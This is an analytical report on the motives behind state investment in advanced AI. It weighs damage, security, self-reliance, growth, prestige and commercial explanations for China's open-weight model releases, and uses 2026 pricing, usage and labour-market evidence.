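# Why States Invest in Advanced AI: Judging Strategic Against Commercial Motives

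## The question, the actors and the competing explanations

Governments in most large economies now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national policy. They pay for computing centres, buy shares in AI companies, restrict trade in the chips that AI needs and promote domestic products abroad. Observers disagree about what these governments want. Some think they are pursuing ordinary economic policy, or following the lead of companies that want customers. Others think they are preparing for conflict. A few think an attack is already under way, in which a state, usually said to be China, uses cheap AI to weaken countries that depend on knowledge work (paid work that consists mainly of handling information, such as programming, law, accounting and design).

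The dispute is sharpest over Chinese companies' practice of giving away AI models that come close to the best American ones. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which President Xi Jinping opened in person. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, reported that the model rivalled leading systems from the American firms Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks, and that its launch contributed to a sharp sell-off in American and South Korean chip shares.

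Peter Burns, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, argues that China uses its AI models as a weapon, which it subsidises and gives away so that American labs lose the profit that justifies their investment. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, treats the same openness as industrial policy. Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has, through subsidies, purchases, finance or rules. In Luong's account, free models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that private companies that could not get enough chips published their models because it made business sense, not as part of a grand strategy.

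### What the Chinese firms give away

A language model such as Kimi K3 consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) private and sell access through an API. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the company runs the model on its own machines, and the customer pays by the amount of text going in and out. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires publishing the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch.

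Publishing a model's weights is irrevocable. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that Chinese rules give the authorities no power to recall copies that people hold abroad. Publishing is also expensive, at least in theory, because the developer forgoes a fee on every use of the model. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, cite an estimate that such a model costs around $200 million to train.

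Developers of open models can still earn some income. The strongest open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so most users pay a provider to run the model for them, and that provider can be the developer. Licence terms also vary. The Chinese firm Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 model under a licence that requires users only to keep the copyright notice. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

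Customers have responded to the price. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that in May 2026 customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to hundreds of models, used the top Chinese labs' systems about as much as the top American labs'. By mid-July, the five most used models there were all Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its figures exclude firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the Chinese share of all AI use by an unknown amount.

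### Who builds frontier AI, and where the state comes in

Companies build the leading models in both countries. In China, they include the internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In the United States, they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which draw on a large, privately funded building programme. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* put the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for 2026 at $650 billion.

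The Chinese state funds AI in several ways. Government guidance funds, which are state-backed and buy stakes in firms in favoured industries, invest in AI start-ups. Provinces hand out vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing cost of training a model. The state also controls access to the market by having companies register their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which had listed 820 language models by early 2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government could stop a company from releasing weights.

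Washington acts largely through trade rules, purchasing and promotion. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and its AI Action Plan supports open-weight models and the export of complete AI systems to allies. A national-security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that neither vendors nor adversaries can switch off the AI the agencies depend on. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The American state therefore also steers and promotes its AI industry, so anyone who treats state involvement as a sign of hostile intent in only one of the two countries has to explain why.

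### Motive, effect and endorsement

Strategic motives concern a state's position relative to other states: its safety, its freedom from pressure, its influence, or a rival's weakness. Commercial motives concern a firm's earnings, survival or ability to win customers. A rough test is whether the motive would remain if the rival state disappeared. A company that cuts prices to win customers would still want them, but a ministry that pays extra for domestic chips because Washington might block foreign ones would have no reason to continue.

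Strategic and commercial motives are hard to tell apart when a state supports its firms in order to strengthen itself. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, draws on the political scientists Linda Weiss and Elizabeth Thurbon, who describe "economic statecraft" as state action, driven by international rivalry, to advance a country's high-tech frontier. They distinguish a "geo-economic" logic, in which the state seeks technological autonomy so that its firms can compete, from a "geo-political" one, in which it seeks superiority for military advantage. Both count as strategic in this report because both presuppose a rival, although the geo-economic kind will often look like ordinary business promotion from outside.

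The effects of an investment in AI are a poor guide to the motive behind it. An American lab loses the same revenue whether its competitor wanted to ruin it, to please Beijing or to find customers. Large effects can also arise without anyone planning them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in scientific papers, found that Chinese-developed models made up 61 per cent of open-weight choices in 2026 among papers that used a single model family. It attributes this to scientists' individual practical choices, which it says can add up to a geopolitical shift in the infrastructure of science. Suppliers' choices can also add up to effects that nobody planned. An effect bears on motive when somebody foresaw it and paid to bring it about, and the evidence of motive is then the foresight and the payment rather than the effect.

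Official endorsement can also mislead, because a government may endorse a policy it did not design. DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025, which took roughly $1 trillion off the value of technology shares. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the Chinese party-state was involved in the breakthrough, and Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by it. The leaders then invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and urged local governments to use AI more. In July 2026, Xi told the Shanghai conference that "we must" encourage open source and openness. Someone who knew only the speech would naturally assume that Xi's government had designed the policy.

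Webster gives two reasons to read the speech more cautiously. Xi's phrase about open source goes back to China's 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have known that large language models were coming. The same speech also called for security and controllability, which weigh against openness. Webster argues that the government's conduct does show that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But finding the releases tolerable falls well short of wanting them in order to hurt somebody.

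Endorsement can still affect later releases, because a government that had no part in the first one may notice that the releases hurt a rival and keep them going for that reason. It could therefore be true that China now lets its firms release models because this damages American firms, even if it is false that China released R1 for that purpose.

### Which part of the state?

Phrases such as "China wants" are shorthand and often mislead, because a state contains many actors. A state actor is any person or body that can commit the state's authority or money, such as a leader, a ministry, a province or city, the armed forces, or a state investment fund. A company becomes a state actor when officials make its decisions, not merely when a state fund owns some of its shares.

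These actors want different things, and the balance between them shifts. Singer and Sheehan trace this shift in China since 2017. The science ministry led at first and pushed rapid development with little regulation. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration, whose main concern is what citizens read and see, took the lead and wrote strict rules on algorithms. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the economy weakened, the Party gave more weight to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body. The actors also disagreed over the rules for generative AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version of July 2023 was less strict.

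Local governments have motives of their own. Provinces and cities offered subsidies, built research parks and competed with one another to become national AI centres. An official in one of them may see the next province as the main rival and use computing vouchers to get companies to move. Treating the total spent on these vouchers as a campaign against America would assume an aim that few of the people spending the money need have had. A state fund may want a return on its stake, while an army that relies on a model has an obvious reason to want the model's weights kept off the internet.

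American officials are also divided. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one). In the same statement, he praised open-weight models and legitimate distillation. Meanwhile, the House committees warned against dependence on Chinese open models, and President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

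A claim about motive is clearest when it names the actor and the decision, because actors can support the same outcome for different reasons. A company may publish a model's weights to get noticed, a regulator may allow the release because the risk looks small, and a leader may praise it because it is well received abroad.

### Six explanations

The damage explanation is the claim that a state backs AI to harm a rival's economy. It has two versions. In version A, the target is the rival's AI companies. Cheap or free models drive down what those companies can charge, investors lose faith, and the rival's AI development slows. In version B, the target is the rival's knowledge workers and service industries, whose work cheap AI replaces. The two versions are hard to reconcile, because version A succeeds if American AI companies fail, while in version B those same companies do much of the damage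 themselves by selling products that replace office workers.

Burns's essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative argues for version A. An obvious objection is that new technologies always become cheap commodities eventually, so falling margins are no sign of warfare. Burns replies that the timing matters. A collapse in margins in 2032, after American labs had earned back their investment, would be a sign of a maturing industry, while a collapse now hits them in the middle of construction. This is a good argument that an early collapse would hurt more, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing chose the timing. Firms can also use the same attack for commercial reasons. Kotasthane and colleagues call it a classic technology strategy to make a competitor's core product too cheap to sustain its business, and they note that the writer Kevin Xu analysed the American firm Meta's release of its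 Llama models in those terms in 2023. For the damage explanation to be true, the state must want to harm its rival, beyond a firm's wish to win its competitors' customers.

The security explanation is that a state backs AI for military, intelligence or domestic-control purposes. China's early spread of AI-powered surveillance fits this explanation, as do American efforts to bring AI into national-security agencies.

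The self-reliance explanation holds that a state backs AI so that rivals cannot cut it off from a technology it needs. Much of the literature on "sovereign AI" concerns this motive. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Their model of competition between states also shows how closely this motive is related to harming a rival, since each state can either build up its own supply of chips, electricity, data and skilled people or degrade its adversary's. A state that only builds up its own supply behaves as the self-reliance explanation predicts, even if the adversary dislikes the result.

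According to the growth explanation, AI support is industrial policy, meant to raise productivity and build domestic industries. Luong's paper fits mainly under this explanation, as does China's "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI in manufacturing, research, education and health care. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that China's 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) had already made open source part of national digital strategy.

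The prestige explanation is that a state backs AI for standing and influence abroad. At the Shanghai conference, Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries and pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. The House Homeland Security Committee makes a darker version of this claim, that open-weight release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. It cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Dependence is a different goal from damage, because a supplier who wants dependent customers needs them to prosper and keep buying. Readers nevertheless often take the committee's report as support for the damage explanation.

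Finally, the commercial explanation is that firms act for profit, survival or market share, and the state follows, permits or endorses what they do. Shao and Graylin hold this view. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" to explain in general terms why a firm might open its models. Early adoption builds a market for the firm's other services and gives it influence over technical standards. State money complicates a purely commercial account of China. The House committee describes leading developers that run heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. But many private technology companies also start out by growing at a loss on patient capital, so the losses alone don't settle whether the motive is commercial.

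Kotasthane and colleagues list five reasons for China's open-weight strategy. Two of them, low training costs and the state's ability to mobilise cheap savings, are best kept out of a list of motives because they explain how China can afford to give models away but not why anyone would want to. Much of the argument from subsidies to hostile intent has the same flaw, since it establishes the means and then assumes the purpose.

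### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions. The predictions here are for pure cases, in which a state has one motive and pursues it competently.

| Explanation | Official documents | Direction of spending | Pricing | Openness | Treatment of the state's own firms | Once a lead is won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, version A (rival's AI companies) | Internal papers discuss rival labs' revenue and investors | Covers losses on sales abroad | Below running cost, above all in the rival's market | Best models open while rivals live by selling access | State keeps firms from raising prices abroad, and pays them for it | Low prices until rivals retreat, then higher ones |
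| Damage, version B (rival's knowledge workers) | Internal papers discuss jobs and services in the rival country | Products that replace foreign office work | Cheapest for foreign employers | Whatever spreads fastest | State shields its own office workers from the same products | Keeps spreading cheap AI abroad |
| Security | Military and police programmes, often secret | Armed forces, intelligence, surveillance | No clear prediction | Strongest models closed | Vetting, defence contracts, limits on foreign ties | Withholds the lead from others |
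| Self-reliance | Worry about dependence and cut-off supplies | Chips, chip-making tools, domestic software | Home buyers pay more for home-made parts | Open while it helps domestic firms catch up | State presses firms to buy domestic, even at a cost | Turns to the next weak link in supply |
| Growth | Targets for productivity and adoption | Factories, hospitals, schools, training | Low at home, profitable abroad | Open where it speeds adoption at home | State backs many firms, then curbs ruinous price wars | Collects export income |
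| Prestige | Leadership, gifts to the world, cooperation | Conferences, training places, aid | Free or cheap for poorer countries | Best models open, with national credit | State celebrates its champions | Keeps giving, and favours friendly states |
| Commercial | Texts follow what firms have already done | Mostly private money seeking a return | Low to win customers, higher once they will pay | Firms differ; laggards open, leaders close | Rules bend to lobbying | Firms charge for their best models |

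Much of the evidence cited in this debate fits nearly every explanation, and national AI plans are the clearest example. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), sovereign AI had become a budget line across most of the G20 by 2026. If having a plan and a budget supported the damage explanation, it would do so for Brazil and Canada as well as China. Governments' stated reasons are also of little help, because they give several at once. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) records an EU programme of 200 billion euros for AI investment amid talk of sovereignty, competition and defence. In Britain it records a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to "enhance UK national security", followed shortly by an "AI Growth Lab". *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national strategies, concludes that policy texts are a more reliable guide to what governments intend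 than to what they go on to do. That may well be right, but when a text lists many intentions, it gives little indication of which matter most.

Talk of leadership doesn't reveal a government's motive either. China's 2017 plan aimed at global leadership in AI by 2030, and American presidents promise to stay ahead, but a government would talk that way whether it wanted growth, weapons or prestige. Subsidies fit all the state-led explanations, and also the commercial one, since firms lobby for them. Only what the subsidies fund can show a government's motive, because their size just shows how much it cares about AI.

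Low prices do little to distinguish between the competing explanations, because both versions of the damage explanation predict them, and so do explanations based on growth, prestige and commercial competition. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) warns against treating the low price of any particular Chinese model as simply the result of a subsidy. Engineering efficiency, commercial strategy and public support all push prices down, and the available information is barely enough to separate their effects.

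Evidence helps distinguish between the explanations when two aims conflict and the state has to give one up. Brookings reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China, Beijing limited imports of the chip to favour its own chip industry. Chinese AI developers were short of computing power and would have gained from the imports. A government whose overriding aim was to undercut American AI companies as fast as possible should have let the chips in, and so should one that simply followed its AI firms' wishes. Beijing put its chip industry first, as the self-reliance explanation predicts, even though its AI developers lost out. This case concerns chips, however, and the officials who decide on chips may have different priorities from those who decide on AI models.

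Timing can also help distinguish between the explanations. The House committee observes that Chinese developers have begun to tighten commercial terms, and interprets this as the point when dependence starts to become profitable. That timing is odd under version A of the damage explanation, because an attacker would want to hold prices down until American labs had lost their pricing power, and Kotasthane and colleagues judge that the labs still had meaningful pricing power in August 2026. The terms so far better fit a firm that needs revenue and charges as soon as customers will pay, though an attacker with a limited budget might also give up on low prices early.

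The same goes for how Beijing uses its new strength in open models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed state registration to release models openly within days of the proposal. A state trying to flood its rival with free models would be unlikely to require licences to export them, but Beijing was evidently still allowing open releases.

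### Mixed motives and the main motive

Governments rarely act for a single reason, so asking what a state would have done without each motive is more useful than picking one row from a table of pure cases. The main motive is the one whose absence would have changed the state's conduct most.

Suppose a hypothetical government spends 100 units a year on AI. It would have spent 40 if it cared nothing about growth, 70 if it did not fear being cut off by a rival, and 97 if it had no wish to harm that rival. Growth is the main motive in this case. The wish to do harm is real, and an investigator with access to the right minutes might find an official expressing it, but it accounts for only 3 of the 100 units. A single hostile quotation, even a genuine one, therefore does not show that hostility drives much of the spending.

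Kotasthane and colleagues describe China's open-weight strategy as overdetermined, meaning that more reasons support it than it needs. This makes the test hard to apply. If growth, prestige and commercial advantage would each have been enough to produce the same releases, removing any one of them changes nothing, so by the test none is the main motive. A sensible response is to apply the test to the details of the releases, because motives that all lead to a release may still lead to different choices about its timing, its licence, the price of the hosted version and which countries get it first. The main motive may also differ between decisions, such as funding computing centres and letting a company publish its weights.

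Put this way, the accusation that China gives away AI to damage the American economy means that models such as Kimi K3 would have stayed closed, come out later, or cost noticeably more to use if Chinese officials had not wanted to cause that damage.

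## Would damaging a rival's knowledge economy work, and would it pay?

Anyone who accuses a state of planning to damage a rival's knowledge economy should be able to explain how the plan would hurt the rival and why the state would gain more than it lost. A weak explanation doesn't disprove the accusation, because governments do adopt bad plans. But it makes the accusation initially less likely to be true, so the accuser needs more direct evidence.

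### Who makes the claim

The phrase "AI overproduction" comes from Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Slope of Hope's *Is China About To Wreck Tech?* reprinted his answer to someone who had asked on X why China was giving its AI models away. He predicted "a complete blitz" of open Chinese models for computer vision, robotics and image generation, apparently intended "to take the profit out of AI". He also admitted he was "just inferring this from public statements". A summary of a later post by AIGazine omits that caveat and describes a deliberate strategy to flood the market, crush Western margins and win in hardware.

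This is version A of the damage explanation, aimed at the rival's AI companies. Srinivasan rejects the premise of version B, that cheap AI replaces knowledge workers. In notes published in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025), he argues that AI "doesn't really take your job". It makes people passable at jobs they never trained for, though a specialist is often still needed for polish. He made the same argument in an April 2026 interview, a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026).

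Other commentators differ mostly in how much intent they see, and none of them argues for version B. Burns sees a deliberate attack. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, an AI entrepreneur writing as bturtel compares free models to the subsidised exports that hollowed out American manufacturing, but applies the comparison "whether intentional or not" and allows that Beijing may only want faster adoption at home. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot in *The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class* (2026), thinks China wants cheap models because it sells chips and electricity. The analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, agrees about the hardware motive and adds that China would also be glad to weaken the American labs, but he considers the alarm about Chinese models overblown, at least economically.

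### Commoditising a complement

Srinivasan, Hotz and Thompson all rely on an idea from business strategy that the software developer Joel Spolsky set out in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". Commoditising a product means getting many sellers to offer nearly identical versions, so that competition drives the price down to the lowest they can sustain.

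Microsoft did this to the personal computer. It gave IBM a non-exclusive licence to its operating system so that it could also sell to firms copying IBM's machine. Computers became cheap and nearly interchangeable, so more people bought them, and those buyers needed an operating system. Computer makers ended up with thin margins, although Microsoft wasn't hostile to them and wanted them to sell as many machines as possible.

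In China's case, the argument is that free software makes the country's robots, solar panels and other hardware more useful. Kotasthane and colleagues divide the AI industry into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. They argue that China's export strengths are in energy and infrastructure, and that free models raise demand for both. Thompson notes that Xi's Shanghai speech linked openness to AI's move "from the digital world into the physical world", where China dominates.

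This supports the growth explanation of motive more than the damage explanation. A country that makes robots would want cheap robot software even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed. On that explanation, the American labs' lost profits are a by-product, much like the computer makers' thin margins. Srinivasan's post combines the two explanations by presenting the destruction of profit as the goal and hardware sales as the reason for it.

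It is also unclear how much of the value would go to China, because a free model complements everybody's hardware. An American company can run a Chinese model on rented Nvidia chips in an American data centre, and bturtel points out that the Chinese developer earns nothing from this. Nvidia therefore has the same incentive that commentators attribute to Beijing. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips. China's gain is clearer where it makes the machine that the model controls, or where customers rent a Chinese cloud. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, partly because developers were building on its free Qwen models.

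Spolsky's essay also explains how the strategy can fail. In 2002 offices stayed with Microsoft's software even when the alternative was free, because switching took time and trouble. Switching between language models is much easier, and according to bturtel it can mean changing a single setting. This helps an attacker take customers from American labs but also makes those customers hard to keep. Thompson finds that the labs' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, are "quite sticky", which gives the labs some protection as long as they sell the tool along with the model.

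### Did Chinese models push American prices down?

Version A depends on a chain of four steps: free models lower the prices rival labs can charge, the labs earn less, they fund less research, and value moves to industries where the attacker is strong. There is good evidence for the first step, or at least for the fall in prices.

*Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive was considering a 75 per cent price cut to counter gains by Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models. Two weeks later OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent, but left the price of Sol, the strongest, unchanged. In September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which costs about 40 per cent less to run than its predecessor, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 versions of Sol and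 Luna at about half the earlier prices.

The table gives list prices from that period. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a little shorter than a word.

| Model | Developer | Month (2026) | Dollars per million tokens in | Dollars per million tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 3.00 | 15.00 |
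| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | OpenAI | July | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | September | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | September | 0.10 | 0.50 |

By September, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Sol for less per token than Moonshot had charged for Kimi K3 in July. But models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so prices per token can be misleading. Thompson cites reports that Kimi K3 uses many more than GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to cancel its price advantage. Shao and Graylin, however, cite a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60 per cent less per task than Luna, even after Luna's 80 per cent price cut.

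OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a 20 per cent fall in the cost of serving the model and a rise of more than 15 per cent in the efficiency of generating tokens. Even if these gains are entirely separate, together they lower the cost of a token by about 30 per cent, well short of 80 per cent. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures, and these might account for the rest. But OpenAI made the deepest cut on its cheapest model, where free alternatives are the closest substitutes, and did not cut the price of its strongest model. It seems to have considered competitors when deciding where to use its savings.

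Not all of those competitors were Chinese. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both pressure from Chinese open-weight models and intense competition with Anthropic. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* notes that the cuts came a few days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 and Google launched two models built for low running costs. Reports on the September cuts also differ on the cause. *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, attributes them to continuing pressure from Chinese models. In Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war with each other and that technology markets normally work this way.

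Customers also put pressure on prices. In June a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) links this pressure to Chinese competition, since rising bills sent customers looking for cheaper models, which Moonshot and DeepSeek offered.

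Chinese models probably made the price cuts earlier and deeper, though nobody has measured by how much. Prices would have fallen substantially anyway, because three large American companies were competing for the same customers. Chinese firms were also cutting prices against one another at home. In *AI for less*, Jiang (2026) described a "land grab" in June 2026, with companies discounting to win market share. They would hardly need an anti-American plan to do the same abroad, but that doesn't settle whether any of their prices are below cost.

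### Are the labs running out of money for research?

The evidence for the next two steps is much weaker. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That is about 3.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, which rose to $17.0 billion from $11.6 billion the quarter before. Growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames a period when the quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to OpenAI's. The company's profit margin also fell, which it attributed primarily to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

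Usage figures overstate how much money American labs have lost to Chinese competitors. Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 were Chinese. Yet Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Customers appear to use the cheap Chinese models for bulk work and pay American labs for difficult work.

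AI research is also well funded. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. An attacker who wanted to exhaust its funds would have to keep prices down for years, and would also have to contend with Google, which can fund AI from its other businesses.

Thompson adds that American prices were already unusually high. Demand for the best models exceeds what the available chips can serve, so labs charge more than they could if there were enough chips. When prices fall, the labs first lose the extra profit that came from this scarcity. If AI use then grows quickly, they can make up much of the loss by selling more.

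Even if AI became a true commodity, the labs with the lowest costs would still make money. In Thompson's example, three suppliers can each produce ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers want 25 units at a price of $20. The first supplier earns $10 a unit and the second earns $5, while the third earns nothing and eventually goes bankrupt. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably have some of the lowest costs for frontier-quality work, because they serve many customers and their models need fewer tokens. If so, Chinese suppliers would have to beat them on cost or accept losses for as long as the attack lasted.

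The labs do have one serious weakness, which is the size of their fixed commitments. Anthropic has signed leases and purchase agreements worth about $895 billion, of which nearly $70 billion falls due within a year, and it has to pay regardless of what its models sell for. Commitments this large strengthen Burns's point about an early collapse in margins. A modest fall in prices would not ruin Anthropic, but a deep one combined with disappointing demand might.

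### What the rival country would lose

Even if the labs suffered badly, the harm to their country would be much smaller than the harm to them, because most of their customers live there too. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs sell $100 billion of access to their models each year, 70 per cent of it to American buyers, and that free Chinese models force them to cut prices by 60 per cent. If customers use the same amount of AI as before, the labs lose $60 billion in revenue. But American buyers save 60 per cent of the $70 billion they used to spend, which is $42 billion. The country as a whole is therefore $18 billion worse off, the same amount that foreign buyers save.

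But lower prices would make more uses of AI worthwhile, so customers would use more of it. Suppose that usage doubles, that demand rises steadily as the price falls, and that the labs at least cover their running costs on the extra sales. Buyers would then gain, on average, about half the price cut on each new use. American buyers would gain roughly another $21 billion in total, which would turn the national loss of $18 billion into a gain of $3 billion.

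The buyers in this example are banks, law firms, software companies and consultancies, so Version A takes money from the companies that sell AI and gives much of it to firms that do knowledge work. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, has already saved money this way by building its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead of training one from scratch. Shao and Graylin similarly argue that an American ban on open-weight models would leave American companies paying more than their foreign competitors. It would be odd for a state to try to ruin a knowledge economy by first cutting its costs.

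The national loss is larger if the labs' lost revenue would have paid for valuable research. Suppose the labs respond to the price fall by cutting research spending by $20 billion, and each dollar of that research would have been worth two dollars to the country. If usage stays the same, the national loss then rises from $18 billion to $38 billion. It could be far larger if the missing research would have kept the United States ahead in a technology with military uses, or if the country lost the ability to do such work at all. bturtel worries about losing that ability. When American firms moved production abroad, they also lost skills and suppliers, and cheap open models might similarly leave the country with more engineers who adapt models and fewer who can build them.

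Version A thus makes sense mainly as a plan to slow American research. So far there is little sign of that happening.

### Would cheap AI ruin the knowledge workers?

In version B, employers replace programmers, accountants and paralegals with cheap AI, and foreign clients who used to buy these services do the work themselves.

Within one country, however, most of this is a transfer, so an attacker who counts all the lost wages as damage to a rival's economy overstates the damage. If an American law firm replaces a worker on $100,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000, the worker loses $100,000, and the firm, or its clients if it lowers its fees, gains $90,000. The country still gets the same legal work done. It is poorer by at most the $10,000 that the AI costs, and it comes out ahead once the worker finds another job that pays more than that. Losing the job may still be a disaster for the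 worker, and many such losses could cause a political crisis or a slump in spending.

Exports are different, because a country that loses a foreign client loses the income outright. The United States and Britain are the world's two largest exporters of services, and India sells programming and office work to companies around the world. India is arguably the most vulnerable of the three, since much of what it sells is skilled work at a lower price than Western staff charge, which AI now also offers. But India also gains as a buyer of AI. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a venture investor who reported that Indian start-ups had cut their AI costs by "an order of magnitude" by switching to Chinese models.

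In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies such as the United States and Britain, and about 40 per cent in emerging markets such as China and India. It expected about half of the affected jobs in advanced economies to benefit. The estimate predates AI agents that can work on their own for hours, so it is a better guide to how the two groups compare than to how many jobs are at risk today.

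A campaign against knowledge work would hit a larger share of the American workforce but far more people in China. China has more than 700 million workers, so if the 40 per cent figure holds there, AI will affect more than 280 million Chinese jobs, compared with about 100 million in the United States.

White-collar employment in the United States has weakened. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the two groups name AI only as a possible cause. Employers had also hired heavily after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so some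 weakness was likely even without AI.

The timing also makes it harder to blame China. The decline began in April 2023, almost two years before DeepSeek released R1. In late 2024 Chinese open models accounted for only 1.2 per cent of usage on OpenRouter. They can have contributed almost nothing to the first year and a half of the decline, although they may have contributed since.

### Would China come out ahead?

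American labs are already automating knowledge work as fast as they can, so a Chinese attacker could add only the effect of its own models. OpenAI says that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. The leading Chinese models are around six months behind, so when American labs are cutting the price of a given level of ability that quickly, Chinese competition makes automation somewhat cheaper and brings some of it forward. American labs might have moved more slowly without that competition, but a plan to destroy jobs that they are already automating would achieve little.

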